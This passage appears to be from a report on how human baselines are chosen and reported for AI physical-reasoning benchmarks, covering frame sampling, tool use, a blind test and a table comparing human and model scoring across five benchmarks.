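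Guo and colleagues warn that agreement within a narrow group of annotators does not make an inference about people's thoughts and intentions universal. They treat scores on these questions as measures of agreement with the annotators rather than of truth about the people shown. If the 20 participants had similar backgrounds to the reviewers, shared habits of interpretation could have raised the human score on other questions too.

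Neither these concerns nor differences in the way videos are shown to models and people are likely to account for a 40-point gap. GPT-6 Astra received each video as still frames, at most two per second, and could have missed fast events between them. Its score on videos rose from 33.8% with ten frames to 51.7% with up to 500. But the gap is about as wide on still images, where people scored 94.1% and Astra 55.6%.

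The harness does change the gap. Guo and colleagues gave four models software tools that could crop and enlarge pictures, and tested them on 388 of the questions. Claude Opus 5 improved from 30.8% to 51.3%, and GPT-6 Astra from 54.4% to 59.3%. The tools reduced most kinds of error, but the models still treated objects that overlap in a picture as lined up in space. They made this error 102 times without tools and 101 times with them, because enlarging a flat picture does not restore its depth. The error matters for physical prediction because two objects that overlap in a picture may be too far apart to collide.

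Without the images, Astra scored 6.6%, mainly on questions with two possible answers. Elorian's claim that the checklists prevent models from passing by guessing is therefore slightly too strong. The prompt for this blind test told the model not to guess, so a model that tried to guess might have scored higher.

### Reporting a human baseline

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, sets out what to report about a human baseline. A report should give the number of participants, their qualifications and how the researchers recruited them. It should describe the test conditions, including the resources participants could use, and any differences from the models' version of the test. If the human result is neither an average nor the same measure as the models' result, the report should justify the choice. A report without a human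 baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or impractical.

Developers did not consistently work this way in 2025. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three reports on leading models from that spring with the standard and found noticeable differences, though these concern reporting in general, not only human baselines.

Most of these requirements apply equally well to physical benchmarks. The requirement to justify an unusual measure would affect both IntPhys 2 and AutumnBench. Warrier and colleagues give a reason for using the 80th percentile. *IntPhys 2* explains that it shows each model's best run to make up for the models' limited memory, but it justifies the majority vote only by the general aim of reliable data. Physion and Humanity's Sixth Sense use averages, which need no special justification.

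The right human result to use depends on what the reader wants to know, so no single choice can be built into a reporting standard. A factory that may replace a single inspector with a model needs the score of a typical trained inspector. A researcher who wants to know whether a video contains enough information to answer a question learns more from a vote among participants or from the best participants' results. Publishing every individual answer would let readers calculate the figure they need and apply the same rule to people and models.

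These are the choices behind the human scores of the main benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Human sample | Conditions for people | Human result | Model result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntPhys 2 | At least 45 people, three per video | Whole video, after ten plausible examples | Majority vote: 96.4% on the main set, 92.4% on the held-out set | Best of about a dozen runs on the main set, one run on the held-out set |
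| AutumnBench | 517 online participants, 20 attempts per problem | Tutorial, then a world that runs in real time | 80th percentile for each problem: 90.2% overall | One attempt per problem, without time pressure |
| Physion | 800 online participants, 112 of them excluded | First 1.5 seconds of each scene, after ten practice scenes | Average of individuals: 71% | Accuracy after fitting to 1,000 labelled examples per type of scene |
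| Humanity's Sixth Sense | 20 annotators, apparently one answer per question | Answers in their own words, as for the models | Share of correct answers: 93.1% | Average of three attempts |
| ARC-AGI-3 | About ten members of the public per game | No instructions, one attempt, about 20 minutes | Median number of actions among those who finished a level | Square of the human median divided by the model's number of actions |
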